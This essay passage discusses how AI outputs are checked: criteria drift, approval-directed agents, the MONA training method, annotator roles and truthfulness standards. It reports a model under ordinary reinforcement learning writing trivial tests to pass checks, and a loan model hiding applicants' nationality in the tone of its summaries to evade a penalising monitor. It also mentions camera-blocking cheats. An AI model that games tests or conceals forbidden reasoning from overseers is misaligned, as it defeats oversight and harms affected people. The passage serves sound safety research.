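Someone had to choose the problems whose true answers kept that last model from collapsing. Every check depends on similar choices. People pick the criterion, turn it into a test, and decide whether the output or the test is at fault when an output fails.

A sceptic can argue that if people's approval of an output is unreliable, so is their approval of a test. A developer can check the test, for instance by running it on solutions known to be correct, but someone had to approve those solutions too. The chain always ends with a person who judges that a criterion is right, so the sceptic concludes that checking is only an indirect form of approval.

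Criteria also depend on human approval, but approving a criterion in advance is more reliable than approving an output. Someone who approves a criterion hasn't seen the output yet, so a persuasive output can't sway them. Other people can read the criterion and object to it. One criterion can also cover thousands of outputs, so people can spend weeks on it, whereas the evaluators who were misled by wrong programs had ten minutes for each. People will still make mistakes in criteria, as experts did in the formal statements of published theorems, but those mistakes are in a short text that anyone can examine.

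### Criteria that change when people see outputs

People often don't know what they want until they see outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine experienced developers use EvalGen, a tool that turns criteria written in ordinary language into automatic checks. The task was to judge how well a model picked out the people, companies and other entities mentioned in tweets. Two participants first required every entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing the outputs required this only of most. Another had not considered whether "Nike" should count if the tweet said "#Nike". Shankar and colleagues call such changes criteria drift and doubt that more time would end them, because new outputs keep raising questions.

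*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar changes and asked whether people were revising their standards or just reacting to the outputs in front of them. The "#Nike" case looks like a real discovery, since nobody had thought of the question until they saw the output. The change from "all" to "most" may be another, or the participants may have lowered their standard to match what the model could do.

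A developer can allow for both by letting people revise the criteria on one batch of outputs, then applying them unchanged to a new batch. The judgment still comes before the outputs it applies to, as the reply to the sceptic requires. But the developer has to repeat this when the model changes, because the new model may make mistakes nobody has seen before.

The reply is weaker when models write the tests. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a Google DeepMind model to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. They rewarded the model for valid and correct tests, whether or not the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, sometimes giving every test in a set the same expected output. Its programs passed these tests but did badly on tests the researchers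 had held back.

The model wrote those tests in advance, and anyone could have read them. Inspecting them one at a time would have turned up nothing wrong, because the fault was in what the set left out. People may not inspect the tests at all. One EvalGen participant would read a check of about ten lines, but would probably look only at the results of a longer one. So the reply holds only if someone other than the model being judged has examined the tests as a set.

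### An overseer who approves each step

There is also a positive case for approval. In the 2014 Arbital essay *Approval directed agents*, Paul Christiano imagines an agent called Arthur with an overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after long thought, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. An agent built to maximize profit has a reason to use any profitable method, including fraud its owner would forbid. Arthur has no reason to use a method Hugh would reject, because it would get a low rating however profitable it was.

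Hugh's ratings have to reflect the stakes. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead rates driving onto a collapsing bridge at −1,000, the expected rating falls to about −9, and Arthur finds another route.

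Christiano argues that such an agent fails gracefully. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly, and Hugh will probably notice, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake. The measured failures of approval suggest this is too optimistic. Christiano concedes that Arthur might find actions that Hugh overrates because he doesn't understand them. He answers that Arthur should also choose its internal reasoning steps by Hugh's approval, so that it would not look for Hugh's errors. He thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent agent this way.

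Farquhar and colleagues turned part of this idea into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). The two methods train an action on different quantities:

ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later

The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing the action's results. So an action that secretly sets up a later gain earns nothing extra unless the overseer can see why it would be useful.

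In one experiment, a model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. The model was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a second model penalized any summary that revealed it. The researchers had invented the applications so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow (income minus expenses) predicted it only 70 percent of the time.

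With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's decisions were almost always right, and it rarely received the penalty. It had learned to hide each applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher who earned slightly more than she spent as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, but warned that an English teacher with identical finances had very little disposable income. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's score dropped sharply.

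According to Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post on *MONA*, the model trained with MONA on the same rewards scored about 70 percent, close to the best possible without using nationality. Changing the nationality did not change its decisions. MONA therefore lowered measured performance by about 30 points, although in this case the designer didn't want those points.

The tradeoff can be harder to accept elsewhere, because MONA also prevents a model from learning good strategies that its overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues intend it for systems much more capable than people. They do not recommend it for current systems, whose mistakes people can usually detect and correct.

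How much performance is lost also depends on the overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used a small grid puzzle in which an agent can block a camera and then score twice. In the original data, the agent cheated 91.5 percent of the time with ordinary training. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with trained classifiers, the best agent still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million originally, so longer training might have helped. An agent that rarely achieves anything also has few chances to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence for the method.

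### Rewarding outcomes or steps

MONA is one answer to the more general question of whether to reward the outcome or the steps that led to it. Outcome rewards, which include most of the checks used in RLVR, let a model discover things that no overseer would have suggested. In its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move would probably have rejected it. The outcome reward was safe to use because the rules of Go settle who has won. If the reward may be wrong, a move that nobody understands might be brilliant or exploit the error, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

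The theorem of Wen, Liu and colleagues explains why the loan model learned to reason from nationality. That reasoning led to correct decisions more often than reasoning from cash flow did, so the reward for correct decisions favoured it even though the designer had forbidden it.

Adding rewards for good steps doesn't necessarily solve this. The loan model already received a penalty for bad summaries, but the reward for the final decision still influenced how it wrote them, so it learned to write summaries that looked acceptable and also led to high scores. Farquhar and colleagues then scored each summary by whether a frozen model made the right decision from it. The trained model again hid the nationality in the summary's tone, even with MONA. So step rewards prevent this problem only if they don't depend on the outcome.

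They also do not prevent deception within a single step. For example, MONA does not stop a chatbot from winning immediate approval by agreeing with a user's false belief. One reader of the blog post asked whether a model trained this way would just learn to produce actions that look good to its judges. Another replied that people are easier to fool about the result of a task lasting weeks than about one step of it. This is plausible as long as each step is small enough to understand, but smaller steps require more approvals.

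### When the preference is the fact

Human approval is sometimes part of what makes an output good, as well as a fallible way of finding out whether it is. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, the people who compare outputs for RLHF. They may apply the developer's own views to cases the developer has no time to judge, provide evidence about a fact or about what their community thinks, or have some authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave.

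Suppose 60 of 100 annotators accept a response and 40 reject it. If they were asked whether it gives the correct maximum dose of a drug, one group is wrong, and the developer should look up the dose. If they were asked whether they find a joke offensive, both groups can be right. The developer wanted to know how the annotators split, and recording only the majority's verdict would lose part of that information. If they were asked whether a chatbot should be allowed to tell the joke, a vote might settle the matter even for those who lost.

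Coyne thinks a vote has this authority only if the annotators are a random or representative sample and the developer has agreed to be bound by them. Visitors to a website like Chatbot Arena don't meet the first condition, so their votes are at most evidence of what those visitors like.

Tone is the simplest case where a person's preference is enough to judge an output. If a user asks for a less formal email, they decide whether it is informal enough. Helpfulness is less clear-cut, because users can be wrong about whether an answer helped, even though only they know what they were trying to do.

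Consent is an act rather than an opinion, so a prediction can't replace it. Even a very accurate prediction that a user would agree to have old files deleted does not give an agent permission to delete them. A reward model can estimate a person's opinion of tone, with some error, but it can't consent on anyone's behalf. A program can still check that the agent asked first and deleted only the files the user named.

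People disagree about whether moral facts exist. If they do, annotators judging moral advice can be wrong about them, even when most agree. If they don't, people's considered views may be all a developer has to go on. Either way, someone deciding whether to move a parent into a care home needs accurate facts about the homes, and checking an AI's claims about them can help.

Medical advice combines facts and preferences in a single answer. Suppose a patient with back pain can have an operation, which ends the pain for 70 percent of patients but leaves 5 percent with permanent numbness, or take tablets, which end the pain for 40 percent. A developer can check these figures against clinical trials. How bad the numbness would be is for the patient to say. If ending the pain is worth 1 and numbness is worth −x, the operation is the better choice when:

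0.7 − 0.05x > 0.4, or x < 6

The threshold of six comes from the trials, and which side of it a patient falls on depends on their preferences. A thumbs-up for the whole answer mixes the two. The patient may approve of advice based on wrong figures, and a doctor who finds the figures correct may approve of an operation that this patient would regret. Coyne recommends that developers split such judgments into separate questions and use a suitable method to answer each one. Here they would check the figures against the trials, ask the patient about the numbness, and then check that the recommendation follows from both.

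### Who settles contested facts

People can also disagree about the facts, and then someone has to decide which answer counts as correct. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes standards for what AI systems may assert, based on whether a statement is true (truthfulness) rather than whether the system believes it (honesty). A system's beliefs are hard to establish, and an honesty standard could reward a system for coming to believe convenient falsehoods.

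Since no system can always be right, Evans and colleagues would penalize only negligent falsehoods. These are statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false. They propose one kind of institution to rule on disputed statements and another to certify systems as reliably truthful.

Here an institution makes the final judgment. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture it and use it for censorship or propaganda, or that its view of the truth could become too rigid. They want AI systems to remain free to propose unconventional theories, and they don't want the institution to rely heavily on precedent.

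Critics of the proposal fear that certified systems would repeat an official view, and that the certificate would make people more likely to believe it. The institution could also favour one side without making any false rulings, by choosing whose statements to examine or by taking one politician's "never" literally and another's as "hardly ever". Requiring caveats on controversial claims would not fully solve this, because people also disagree about which claims are controversial. But many of the questions people ask AI systems are not political, and a standard limited to clear errors could be useful there. The risk grows if the institution later starts ruling on disputed questions.

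*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a post from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, illustrates the critics' fear with an imagined chatbot in 1543, trained on church texts and asked about Copernicus's theory that the Earth moves round the Sun. The chatbot answers that the theory is false, which is honest because that is what it learned. An institution run by the church would have certified it as truthful. The post calls a model truth-seeking if it can use reasoning to challenge what it learned in training, for example by asking which theory better predicts what astronomers will see.

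Outside fields like mathematics, there is no direct check for this, so the post lists seven ways of failing at it, including repeating common wisdom, hiding confusion, and writing too vaguely to be refuted. Another, confirmation bias, can be measured without an answer key. A perfectly rational reasoner can't predict which way further thought will move its beliefs, because if it could, it would already have changed them. If a model tends to start at 70 percent confidence and end at 80 percent after reasoning, its reasoning is biased towards what it already believed. But a model that never changed its mind would also pass this test, so passing doesn't show that a model reasons well.

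The researchers found promising measures for six of the seven failures, but not for vagueness. They tried to measure vagueness by how much a response helped another model predict the results of web searches. Different predicting models gave conflicting scores, which is a good reason to reject the measure. The scores also didn't correlate with ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), but this is a weaker reason because the site's users may like vague answers. The post uses the same ratings to support its measure of whether a model's beliefs are consistent, so that support is weak too.

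About half of the time, training a model to do better on one measure either had no effect on the others or made the model do worse on them. A developer therefore can't use these measures to train for truth-seeking in general, and has to decide which failures matter most for the intended use.

### What a correct output leaves open

If Lean accepts a proof, users don't need to trust the model that wrote it. But a bank that lets a model decide on loans for a year relies on many decisions that nobody has checked yet, so it needs evidence about the model as well as its past outputs.

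The loan experiment shows why correct outputs may not provide that evidence. Testing the model on more applications from the same source would have produced another nearly perfect score, because nationality always predicted the right decision there. Such tests could not reveal that the model was deciding by nationality. The researchers exposed this fault by changing only the nationality, a test they chose because they already suspected the fault. A real application contains many other details that a model might misuse, and someone has to decide which ones to vary.

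The model's written reasoning would not have revealed the fault either. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality in its summary. The model still left the nationality out and hid it in the tone. The researchers think it already tended to avoid the subject before this training, so a model may conceal a reason that nobody has penalized it for stating.

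Models that behave alike on the tested tasks can also behave differently elsewhere. In Anthropic's experiment on reward hacking, how often the model cheated on its programming tasks would not have predicted whether it misbehaved more widely. That depended on whether the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable.

Approving each step doesn't remove the uncertainty. MONA removes one incentive to pursue hidden plans, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model may act on other aims it has acquired, even though this training never rewarded them. A bank could let a tested model decide small loans, leave large ones to people, and keep testing the model with altered applications. The test results can help the bank estimate the risks, but people still have to decide how large a loan the model may approve alone.
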